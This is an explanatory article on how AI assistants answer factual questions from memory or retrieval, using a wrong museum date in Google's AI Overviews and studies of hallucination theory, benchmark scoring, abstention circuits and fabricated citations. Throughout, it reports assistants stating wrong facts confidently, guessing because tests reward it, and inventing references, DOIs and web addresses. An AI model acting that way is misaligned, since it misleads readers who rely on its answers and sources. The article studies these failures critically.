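# AI models as sources of fact: answering from memory, retrieving sources, and citing them

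## What a source is, what a retriever is, and which one an AI assistant is

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary prose. Many of those questions are about facts, such as the year of a treaty or the usual dose of a drug. The assistant can answer from what its language model learned in training, or it can retrieve documents first and write an answer from them. The two kinds of answer look much the same on the screen, but they go wrong for different reasons, and readers have to check them in different ways.

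A good part of the world now looks things up this way. Google shows an AI Overview, a machine-written summary with links, above the ordinary results of many searches. In *I/O 2026*, Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), put the feature's audience at more than 2.5 billion people a month, and that of AI Mode, a separate feature of Google Search, at a billion or more. *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice* (Southern, 2026) reported that the standalone Gemini app reached a billion monthly users in August. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly ChatGPT users in September, according to EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users*. It would be a mistake to rank these numbers, because OpenAI counts by the week and Google by the month, and Google has not disclosed how far the audiences of AI Overviews and AI Mode overlap.

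Not all of that use is looking things up. Adam Fry, who runs consumer products at OpenAI, said in November that ChatGPT gets about a fifth as many search-type queries as Google, according to the Chinese financial news site 金融界 (*OpenAI消费者产品负责人称，ChatGPT周活跃用户达12亿、过去60天新增约2亿*, 2026). Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, so ChatGPT would handle roughly a trillion, depending on what OpenAI counts as a search.

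Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About half use chatbots, and about four in ten use them to search for information. Six in ten read the AI summaries in search results, and another tenth were not sure whether they had ever read one. That uncertainty is understandable, because people open a chatbot on purpose, whereas a summary appears unasked on a page they were going to visit anyway. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, ran 55,393 trending searches through Google over 40 days in spring 2026. Google showed an AI Overview for 13.7% of all the searches and for 64.7% of those phrased as questions.

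### What a language model has in its memory

An AI assistant writes with a language model, a large mathematical function that takes text and returns a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next. Its developers train it on an enormous quantity of text. Each training step slightly adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of internal numbers, to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. To write an answer, the program picks a likely next piece, adds it to the text and runs the function again.

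Facts get into a model's weights as a by-product of learning to predict text. To predict well what follows "Bob Marley died in", a model has to favour 1981, and after enough training it does. Nobody entered that date by hand, and the model has no table that stores it. Once training ends, the model no longer has the training text, only the weights that the text shaped. Researchers call whatever a model can state from its weights alone its parametric knowledge; a plainer name is "model memory".

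The model's memory stops at the point where its developers stopped gathering text. It also doesn't include a record of where each fact came from. The model may have learned the date of Marley's death from thousands of pages, but it can't look up which ones.

The alternative is to give the model documents to work from. A search system finds some pages, the program places their text in front of the model together with the question, and the model writes its answer as a continuation of both. This is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It is usually, and fairly, compared to an open-book exam, with answering from memory as the closed-book version. AI Overviews are open-book systems. Xu and colleagues describe them as a custom version of Gemini that works alongside Google's ranking system and its database of facts about the world, and is intended to let readers trace every claim to a page.

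A model that retrieves pages still draws on its memory. Its weights are unchanged, and it still produces likely text; the pages only change which text is likely. When a sentence in the answer agrees with a page, it may have come from the page or from memory, and a reader cannot tell which from the wording.

### The catalogue, the encyclopedia and the witness

A source is a person, document or record that a claim is based on. Other people can consult it and judge it by its words. A retriever finds sources and points people to them, but doesn't vouch for their contents.

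A library catalogue is only a retriever. If the library owns a flat-earth book, a good catalogue lists it with the right shelf number. A wrong shelf number would be an error in the catalogue, but the book's false claim about the shape of the earth would not, because the catalogue only lists what the library has and where to find it.

An encyclopedia is a source. Somebody wrote the article on Jamaica, an editor passed it, and a publisher put its name on the volume. A reader can quote page 212 of a given edition, and the next reader will find the same words there. If they are false then the encyclopedia is wrong, and the publisher can be expected to fix it. (Encyclopedias do some retrieving on the side, in their bibliographies, but nobody would accept the bibliography as an excuse for an error in the article.)

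An expert witness in court is also a source, and court procedures help keep it that way. The witness is named and takes an oath. The opposing lawyer can ask how the witness knows something and can read out what the witness wrote years earlier.

An AI assistant can act as either a retriever or a source. It does the catalogue's job when it shows links, but it acts much more like the encyclopedia when it writes three confident paragraphs, and readers will naturally take it that way. Search used to keep the two roles separate. As Xu and colleagues point out, Google chose which pages to list and left readers to judge which ones to open and believe. With an AI Overview at the top of the results, the reader sees a conclusion before any of the listed pages.

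The conclusion is hard to check because there is no fixed page to return to. Google's system may generate a new response each time, so the same question asked twice, seconds apart, can get a right answer and then a wrong one. A model asked how it knows something will also write a plausible reply, but that reply is not a record of where the fact came from.

It is most useful to think of an assistant with search as a retriever that also writes. The linked document is the source that deserves the reader's reliance. An assistant answering from memory sounds like an encyclopedia but has no fixed text or accountable author. Philosophers disagree over whether such an answer could count as testimony, but a person doesn't need to settle that question to check a date.

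Sometimes an AI's written answer contradicts what the retriever found, and the user can see both. *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, gives an example. Late in 2025, Stephen Punwasi, a data analyst in Toronto, asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The AI Overview answered that there were "no credible reports of Hulk Hogan being deceased". Directly below it, Punwasi found a Daily Mail article about the mystery surrounding Hogan's death. Google's retriever had found a relevant article, so the error was in the written answer.

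### When did Bob Marley's house become a museum?

The same article gives an example from the start-up Oumi's audit of AI Overviews for the New York Times. Bob Marley, the reggae singer, bought a house at 56 Hope Road in Kingston, Jamaica, in 1975 and lived there until his death in 1981. His widow, Rita Marley, later turned it into a museum. Oumi asked when the house became a museum, and the Overview answered 1987 and linked to three websites.

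The right year for the museum's opening is 1986, and the evidence is about as strong as it gets for a building's opening date. Daily Gleaner's *Marley Museum Opens* (1986), a photograph on the front page of Kingston's main newspaper on 12 May 1986, shows the prime minister cutting the ribbon at 56 Hope Road the day before, on the fifth anniversary of Marley's death. According to the caption, Rita Marley and the singer's mother are beside him.

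None of the three links led there. One went to the Facebook page of Marley's daughter Cedella, who had posted photographs from a visit to the museum but no opening date. Another went to the travel blog Adventures From Elle, where Elle (2017), in *Bob Marley Museum*, wrote that Marley died in 1981 and that Rita Marley converted the property "six years later", which would be 1987. The third went to the museum's Wikipedia page, which at that time included both 1986 and 1987.

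Like the travel blogger, the Bob Marley Museum's own website dates the conversion to six years after 1981. A 2015 article in the Jamaica Gleaner, the newspaper that had put the ribbon-cutting on its front page, dates the *decision* to convert the house to six years after the death, which is a year after the prime minister opened the museum. WhichMuseum's *Bob Marley Museum and its collection* gives a third year, 1985. One writer seems to have copied the phrase "six years" from another. Perhaps somebody once counted from 1981 to 1986 and included both years, though that is a guess.

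Now suppose a reader puts the question to three different systems.

An ordinary search page returns a list, which could include the pages just described, with their three different years. That is annoying, but the reader can see that the pages disagree and what kind of page each one is, such as a newspaper from the day after the event or a travel post from 31 years later. The reader has to weigh them. A reader in a hurry might well stop at the museum's own website, which is a sensible choice, and come away with 1987.

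A model answering from memory has no pages to consult. Some of its training text probably contained "1986" and some contained "six years later", so the probabilities for the year may well be split. Suppose 1986 gets 60% and 1987 gets 35%. A program that always picks the most likely option will write 1986 every time, while one that samples in proportion to the probabilities will write 1987 about one time in three. Either way, the reader sees one year stated without qualification and can't tell that the probabilities were split.

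LLMpedia, an encyclopedia generated by language models, shows how fluent model-written prose can be. Its article on the Marley museum describes lectures, music workshops, screenings tied to the Reggae Sunsplash festival, and joint initiatives with archives and museums in London, New York City and Accra. Some or all of this may be true, but it is also what one would expect an article about a music museum to contain. A reader cannot tell from the sentences alone whether the model included a given detail because it is true or because it is typical of such articles.

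In the case that actually happened, the model had search. It retrieved a page with no date, a page with the wrong date and a page with two dates, and it gave a single year. A careful person with the same three pages would have noticed that the Wikipedia page contradicted itself and looked for a fourth. The National Library of Jamaica has the front page of 12 May 1986 online, so a further search could have settled the matter, and an assistant with search can run one. Unlike an answer from memory, the Overview gave links, and a reader who clicked on all three would have known within a few minutes that something was wrong.

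### Three questions about any cited answer

In *Epistemic Alignment*, Clark, Shen and colleagues (2025) describe how a reader has to check a model's claim, going from the claim to the citation, then to the evidence in the source, and then to a verdict. They note that this check can fail if the citation does not exist, the reader cannot access it, it does not support the claim, or the source is unreliable.

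The three questions are whether the cited work exists, whether it contains the claim, and whether the claim is true. The question about truth is a little stricter than the one Clark and colleagues ask about reliability. It should be, because most people would call a museum a reliable source on its own history, yet the museum's website is wrong on this point.

Whether a cited page exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the claim is true are separate questions. Suppose an assistant answers "1987" and cites the museum's website. The page exists and, after some simple arithmetic, supports that year, but the year is wrong, and a reader who checked both the link and the arithmetic would not discover the error.

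Or suppose the assistant answers "1986" and links to Cedella Marley's photographs. The answer is true and the page is real, but the page has nothing about the opening, so a reader who follows the link still has no grounds for believing the answer. Manos Koukoumidis, Oumi's chief executive, described this problem to the New York Times: "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?"

An answer can also be true but cite a made-up source. Suppose a model correctly wrote "1986" but cited a Gleaner article of 20 May that the paper never printed. The year would be right by luck or from memory, and there would be no article to check it against.

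An AI assistant can also give a wrong answer with a good link. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, an AI Overview linked to the organisation's own website, where readers could find Ma on the list of 165 inductees. But according to The Star, the Overview's answer was that there was no record of his induction.

Some of these checks take much more work than others. A person or a machine can usually check whether a work exists in seconds, using a catalogue or a search engine. Someone has to open the work and read the right passage to check whether it contains the claim, which takes little time for a blog post but an afternoon for a 300-page judgment. Checking whether the claim is true can require sources other than the cited work, as it did here with a forty-year-old newspaper that the Overview had not cited.

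An answer from memory often comes with no citation. The reader then has only the truth of the answer to check, but has no source to start from.

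## Answering from memory: how a model recalls facts and why it guesses

A language model learns a fact gradually, because later training on other text partly undoes earlier changes to its weights. *Facts in Stats* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted made-up facts into a model's training text and tracked the probability the model assigned to them. Each appearance of a fact raised its probability slightly, and the gain faded unless the fact appeared again. *LMEnt* (2025) compared versions of a model saved 20,000 training steps apart and found that the model was still learning some facts and forgetting others as training continued.

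A model needs to see a fact many times to learn it. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) reports a test on small models (360 million weights each) trained on text that contained invented facts at different frequencies. Scores on multiple-choice questions about those facts climbed quickly over the first 300 or so appearances and levelled off at around 1,000. Repeating a fact in the same words may not be enough. In controlled experiments that *Facts in Stats* reviews, models could answer questions about a fact only if their training text had stated it in several different wordings.

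Few facts come up a thousand times. Einstein's birthday does, but a retired schoolteacher's may appear once, in an obituary.

The weights don't record which pages a fact came from, because training on each of those pages changes them in much the same way. A model can still learn a claim's source if the training text states it often enough, as it does with Einstein and E = mc². But the model then recalls the source as it would any other fact, and can get it wrong. This is one reason models invent references.

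### Common topics and rare ones

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) measured how uneven recall is. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, without search. An automated service, which Smith co-founded, checked each reference against catalogues, and a language model judged whether it was on topic. Together these checks gave a score between 0 and 1. To estimate how much text about a topic each model had been trained on, the researchers counted the works on that topic in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research.

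Scores rose with the size of the model and the size of the literature on a topic. An S-shaped curve best fit the results for 16 models whose sizes are public. Each tenfold increase in the number of weights moves a model 1.48 units along the curve, and each tenfold increase in the literature moves it 0.46 units, so making a model ten times larger helps about as much as multiplying the literature by well over a thousand. Together, the two factors account for 60% of the variation in scores. Differences in training presumably explain much of the rest, since models of the same size can differ a good deal.

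Even very large models can do poorly on topics with few published works. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion weights, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, but 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion weights to reach 0.90 on the rural topic. Extra size does help models recall less-cited papers. The papers that the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 recalled correctly had a median of 2,419 citations, against 806 for the 405-billion-weight version.

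Their explanation is interference. A network has to hold far more facts than it has independent directions to store them in, so the facts overlap, and recalling one brings up a little of many others. Only frequent facts are strong enough to stand out from this noise. A larger network has more directions, which lowers the noise. The data fit this account but don't prove it, because nobody varied the training text and the model size separately. The study also covers only references in English, and birthdays or drug doses probably wouldn't follow exactly the same numbers.

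### Why a base model makes things up

A model with a weak memory of a fact could, in principle, answer that it is unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for first author Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

They argue that training on text produces such errors even if every sentence in that text is true. This needs proof because some models never make an error, such as one that answers "I don't know" to everything or one that only recites its training documents. But neither does what training aims for, which is to match the whole distribution of text, including the true sentences missing from the training sample.

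The proof compares writing with sorting. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random plausible falsehoods, and try to sort the true from the false. Any language model can serve as the sorter: accept a statement if the model gives it a probability above some threshold, and reject it otherwise. (The threshold is 1 divided by the number of possible falsehoods.) Now suppose the sorter makes mistakes. If it accepts a false statement, the model has a real chance of writing that statement. If it rejects a true one, the model has put too little probability on something that people do say. The missing probability has to go somewhere, and most of it goes to falsehoods, because each person has one right birthday and 364 wrong ones. Adding up the two kinds of mistake gives

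error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of true statements ÷ number of false ones) − δ.

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. A model is calibrated if its statements are true as often as the probabilities it gives them imply, just as it rains on 70% of the days for which a good weather forecaster gives a 70% chance. Here δ is narrower and compares how much probability the model and the real text each put on the statements above the threshold. Training tends to make δ small because, if scaling all those probabilities up or down would improve the model's predictions, further training will scale them.

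OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this. The base model, the version produced by the initial training on text, was well calibrated, but calibration got worse after reinforcement learning. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that assigns equal probability to all 365 dates is perfectly calibrated on birthdays but nearly always wrong.

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) takes from earlier work a distinction between systematic facts, which follow from rules, and arbitrary facts, which one can learn only by being told. A birthday is an arbitrary fact, so if the training text lacks the date, no sorter can do better than chance. Alan Turing had a way to estimate how often the text lacks it. If a fifth of the entries in a birdwatcher's notebook are species that appear there only once, the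 chance that the next bird is a species not yet in the notebook is also about a fifth.

Kalai and colleagues apply the same reasoning to facts. Their singleton rate is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The model may have memorised the birthdays that appeared once, so its errors may be on other birthdays. The number that appeared once indicates how many others are missing from the training data.

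The guaranteed minimum error rate can be well below the singleton rate. The full theorem, which holds with 99% probability, subtracts three amounts from the singleton rate: δ, 2 divided by the number of wrong answers per question, and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For birthdays, the second amount is only half a percentage point. But with a million examples the third is nearly 12 points, so a singleton rate of 20% guarantees a minimum error rate of less than 8%. With 100 million examples, the minimum is about 18%, before subtracting δ.

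This bound develops an older one from *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023). That paper also showed that a calibrated program can make errors at close to this rate, so nobody can prove a much higher lower bound in general. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the older bound in simulations. As the theory predicts, more once-seen facts led to more false statements, but the size of the increase varied greatly with the model and the data. The singleton rate is therefore a poor predictor of any particular model's error rate.

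Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, point out that the 2023 framework counts any statement in the distribution that the training text came from as a fact, and assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. The second assumption is fair for birthdays but less so for the opening year of a museum, which has to come after the house was built and probably after its famous owner died. Das and Srivastava also show that, without a further assumption, the 2023 bound weakens as the training text grows and eventually becomes uninformative. Their own version avoids this problem. In it, a model that puts probability on statements outside its training text will, with high probability, produce some false ones, whether or not it is well calibrated.

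The theorem also doesn't cover mistakes in the training text. Each website that repeats the "six years" mistake about Marley's museum makes it easier for a model to recall.

### Why assistants go on guessing

None of this makes hallucination inevitable in a finished assistant. Kalai and colleagues describe a trivial program that never hallucinates because it looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and otherwise says "I don't know". OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says more plainly that models can abstain when they are uncertain. Developers train base models further to turn them into assistants, partly to stop them making things up, so it is puzzling that assistants still guess so much.

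Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because the tests reward guessing. They looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine marked answers only as right or wrong, giving "I don't know" the same zero as a mistake.

If a model is 30% sure of an answer, its expected score under right-or-wrong marking is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3 points for guessing and 0 for abstaining. Guessing would still have the higher expected score if the model were only 1% sure. On a 100-question exam, a model that knows 60 answers and is 30% sure of each of the other 40 scores 60 if it admits it doesn't know those 40 and about 72 if it guesses.

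The proposed remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t, state it in the question, and take off t/(1−t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper prints 2 here, but its own formula gives 3.) The model that is 30% sure now expects

0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3 = 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8

for guessing, against 0 for abstaining. A model that is 80% sure expects 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and should answer. The break-even point is always t itself, which is why the penalty has this form. On the exam of 100 questions, the honest model keeps its 60 points and the bluffer drops to about −12.

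The arithmetic is sound, but it is less certain that it explains how real assistants behave. Kalai and colleagues show what the tests reward but don't measure how much those rewards shape the models people use. Developers do compete on these benchmarks, though, so the rewards probably have some effect.

A more practical objection is that a penalty helps only a model that can accurately estimate how likely it is to be right. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, and their experiments with the model Qwen3-14B support it. Training with penalties for errors brought no consistent gain. Adding a separate component that learned which answers to release did help, but on a second set of questions the system still scored worse than if it had never answered.

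Even when a model has a search engine, marking its answers only as right or wrong still rewards guessing if the search turns up nothing useful.

### Answering and abstaining inside the model

Researchers can partly trace how a model arrives at an answer or a refusal by finding patterns of internal activity that go with particular concepts, then strengthening or suppressing them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku and found a group of patterns, active by default for any question, that pushes the model towards replying that it has too little information. When the question is about someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, a "known entity" pattern switches on and suppresses the refusal. This pattern stays off for the invented-sounding name Michael Batkin, so the model declines to answer.

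The researchers then switched on the "known answer" patterns for Batkin, and the model fairly consistently replied that he plays chess. Something similar happens without interference when the model's training data included a person's name but little else about them. The name alone suppresses the refusal, and the model gives a plausible answer instead. A half-familiar name may therefore be riskier than an unknown one. Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short questions.

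Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten smaller models, of 3 to 14 billion weights, on questions that have no answer or whose answer is missing from the passage supplied. Before a model writes anything, it computes a score for every possible first word. The researchers subtracted the highest score among words that would begin an "I don't know" from the highest score among words that would begin an answer. The sign of the difference matched whether the model went on to answer in 97.6% of cases. On average, the difference favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

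They traced the decision to answer or abstain to a small part of each network, typically about 5% of its components. A network processes a question in layers, and the signal to answer builds up over the earlier ones, even when the model ends up abstaining. The signal to abstain mostly appears in the last fifth of the layers and is often too weak. Multiplying the output of the answer-promoting components by ten almost eliminated needless abstentions, but models still answered many unanswerable questions even when the output of the abstention-promoting components was multiplied by a thousand.

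These two accounts don't fully agree. Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses by default unless the subject is familiar, whereas the ten smaller models start towards an answer before the signal that they lack one appears. Both accounts may be right, since the models were trained differently and the researchers used different methods. In both, the network contains a usable signal that it lacks the answer but sometimes answers anyway. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a small program to read that signal directly, it chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the models' own first-word scores. They did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, which are the more common worry when someone looks up a date.

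### How dependable memory is now

The most useful current measurements come from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark by the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without search or documents, and are told that abstaining is better than being wrong. A language model then marks each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. On a question that asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

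Three measures come out of this:

- Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model answers correctly.
- The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of all replies that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.
- The index, now called the Net Score, is 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions. It runs from −100 to 100, and a model that always abstains gets 0.

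The hallucination rate is easy to misread. It is the share of a model's failures that are wrong answers, and is a poor guide to how many of its answers are wrong. Two invented models, each asked 1,000 questions, show the difference.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 500 |
| Incorrect | 210 | 20 |
| Abstained | 90 | 480 |
| Accuracy | 70% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 210/300 = 70% | 20/500 = 4% |
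| Incorrect, as a share of answers given | 210/910 = 23% | 20/520 = 3.8% |
| Index | 49 | 48 |

More than three quarters of Model A's answers are right, but someone who saw only the hallucination rates would think most were wrong. Its answers are still wrong about six times as often as the other model's, although the two look interchangeable on the index alone.

The two models score nearly the same on the index because it deducts one point per error, which is the t/(1−t) penalty at t = 0.5. With the three-point penalty for t = 0.75, Model A would score 700 − 630 = 70 points and Model B 500 − 60 = 440. With no penalty, A would lead B by 200 points. Model A is the better choice for a pub quiz, and Model B for questions about drug doses.

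When the benchmark came out in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best index among 36 models, 4.8, and only three models scored above zero. GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, tied for the highest accuracy, 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Scores are now far higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads at its maximum setting with a Net Score of 67 and an accuracy of 79%. The two versions are not strictly comparable, but the change of version can't explain the rise, because the new one dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores.

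Fable's two figures imply that it gets about 12% of all the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate must therefore be near 57%, and about one in eight of the answers it gives is wrong. It is a stronger version of Model A. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, at their medium and high settings, have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, is next at 8%, which shows that a model can do well on this measure by holding back, even if it doesn't know much.

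Published questions may have ended up in training text, but this is unlikely to have raised models' scores much. Artificial Analysis keeps some of its questions private, and across 86 models, scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average.

An error rate of one in eight also shouldn't be applied to everyday questions. Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert could answer, and threw out those that were too easy for leading models. Fable will do much better than that on capital cities and famous birthdays, but could well do worse on a subject with 32 papers written about it.

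## How a model invents a reference

Training text contains millions of reference lists, and nearly all of them give authors, year, title, journal, volume and pages in much the same order, so a model learns the format thoroughly. But most scholarly articles appear in only a few of those lists, too few for the model to recall them reliably. It can therefore write a convincing reference, with a plausible author and a real journal, to an article that does not exist.

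In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) put 144 academic questions to four models without search and asked for five references with each answer. A program searched two scholarly catalogues for every reference and found a match for 38% of those from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and 24% of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o. When the researchers also required works from a given range of recent years, the figures fell to 12% and 2%, yet nearly every reference still had a year within the range. Writing "2023" in the right place is much easier for a model than recalling an article from 2023, especially as its training data may contain little about the newest work.

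### One reference, field by field

Here is a made-up reference of the kind a model might give someone who asks for research on the Marley museum:

> Campbell, D., and Brown, K. (2014). From private home to national shrine: The Bob Marley Museum and heritage tourism in Kingston. *Caribbean Quarterly*, 60(3), 45–62.

Campbell and Brown are common surnames in Jamaica. The title follows the usual academic pattern of a catchy phrase and then a plain description, and it repeats what the user asked about. *Caribbean Quarterly* is a real journal that could well publish such an article. Its volume 60 came out in 2014, a quarterly has a third issue, and 18 pages is an ordinary length. The model writes from left to right, and each field makes the next one easier to predict. A title about Kingston makes a Caribbean journal more likely, and the journal and year determine the volume. This process doesn't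 require all the fields to belong to the same article.

References that models have actually invented look much like this. Walters and Wilder (2023), in *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, checked 636 references that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote for short papers on 42 topics. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%, always with a made-up title in a real journal. The authors' names also tend to be familiar. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, studied references in published work. They found that when an apparently invented reference named real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications than the authors in comparable real references.

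Many references end with a DOI, an identifier that a publisher registers for each article, and it too has a predictable form. In a comment under Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026), a reader listed nine DOIs from a materials science paper and said they lead nowhere. One begins with 10.1016, the prefix of the publisher Elsevier, followed by "compscitech" for the journal *Composites Science and Technology*, the year 2023 and the article number 109856. Anyone who knows the journal and the year can write all of it except the article number.

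A made-up DOI can also belong to another article. In June 2025, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues had GPT-4o write six literature reviews on mental disorders and looked up all 176 references (*Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, 2025). The model had invented 35 of them and supplied DOIs for 33 of those. Twelve of the DOIs were dead, but 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects. Someone who checked only whether the links opened would have accepted those 21 references.

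### Real works with wrong details

A wholly invented reference names a work that doesn't exist, while a corrupted reference names a real work but gets some details wrong, so a patient reader can usually still find it. Of the 141 real works that GPT-4o cited for Linardon and colleagues, 64 had at least one error. The model got the authors, title or journal wrong in about 15% of cases each, volume and page numbers in about 30%, and the DOI in 38%. The higher error rates for numbers would fit with the model having less information to generate them from.

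Search reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash for complete references to 931 real papers, giving them each paper's title and authors and switching search on. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. If the errors had been spread at random across the nine fields, only about a fifth of the references would have been entirely correct, so errors must tend to occur together in the same references. Rao and Callison-Burch report that sometimes a single field is wrong, and sometimes the authors, title and venue are wrong together because the model has in effect described a different work. Accuracy was nearly 28 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, which suggests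 that the models still relied heavily on memory.

### What raises the rate

Linardon and colleagues chose three disorders with literatures of different sizes. GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, the least studied. Narrowing the question had no consistent effect. When the researchers asked about digital treatments instead of the disorder in general, the rate rose from 17% to 46% for binge eating disorder but fell from 32% to 24% for body dysmorphic disorder. GPT-4o wrote each review only once, and one had just 17 references, so these changes could be due to chance. The lower rate for depression is more convincing because it appeared in both the general and the narrow reviews.

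Strict demands for references can also lead to more faulty ones. Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, had Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot write 36 academic-style documents under different instructions. Documents written under stricter citation requirements had more invalid or inconsistent references. Without such requirements, the systems more often made unsupported claims. The study averaged nine documents per system, so it is better evidence that instructions have an effect than of how large that effect is.

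Asking a model for more references doesn't always make it less accurate. When Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for eight references arranged as a survey of a field, the share of Claude Sonnet's references that matched a catalogue rose from 38% to 47.5%. The share for Qwen 2.5, a smaller model, fell from 9% to 2%. A survey probably lets a large model list famous works it remembers, many of which a limit to recent years would rule out.

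Developers have since replaced most of these models, but their successors also invented references when they had to work from memory. For *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, Seifi and Seyfi (2026) asked three models on 10 March 2026 for references on ten topics in the intensive care of brain injuries. They turned search off, required works from 2020 or later, and told the models not to make anything up. Out of 100 references each, DeepSeek-V3 invented 8, GPT-5.3 invented 27 and Grok-4 invented 50. OpenAI and DeepSeek have newer models now, so these rates are not current. Across all three models, 54% of the invented references had no identifier, compared with 26% of the others, so a missing DOI is a mild warning sign.

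### Web addresses that never existed

An assistant with search usually cites web pages, and it can invent their addresses too. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch ran the largest test of this so far in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). They requested each cited page and, if the request failed, looked up the address in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old copies of web pages. If the archive had a copy, the page had once existed and had since gone offline; otherwise, they counted the address as invented.

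The researchers used two sets of answers. In the first, ten systems answered 100 research questions in English and Chinese. The paper reports 53,090 addresses in this set, but the ten systems account for only 23,269. The rest presumably came from 13 other systems that the researchers left out. The second set has 168,021 addresses, from three models answering experts' questions in 32 fields.

For each system, between 3% and 13% of the addresses in the first set were dead and had no archived copy. The table includes six of the ten systems to show the range. Its third column covers all dead addresses, and its last column covers only those without an archived copy.

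| System | Addresses | Dead | Dead, with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

GPT-4.1, GPT-4o search preview and the smaller versions of both cited some dead web addresses, none of which had an archived copy. A system that copies addresses from a search index should occasionally cite a page that has since gone offline but was archived, so these four models may have been writing some addresses from memory.

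Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report, invent a larger share of the web addresses they give than ordinary assistants with search do (10.7% against 4.8%). But they tested only two such agents, and nearly three quarters of the addresses came from Google's. OpenAI's agent did better than six of the eight ordinary assistants. The comparison is therefore evidence of a problem with one product in 2025, but only weak evidence about agents in general.

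In the larger set, 8.2% of addresses were dead, ranging from 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of Claude's links on healthcare and medicine, 17.4% were dead, compared with 4.0% in mathematics. These figures don't separate invented addresses from pages that have gone offline. The researchers also took the addresses from the search tools' records, not from the models' text, so the models probably invented few of them. The range of 3% to 13% therefore applies only to the ten older systems.

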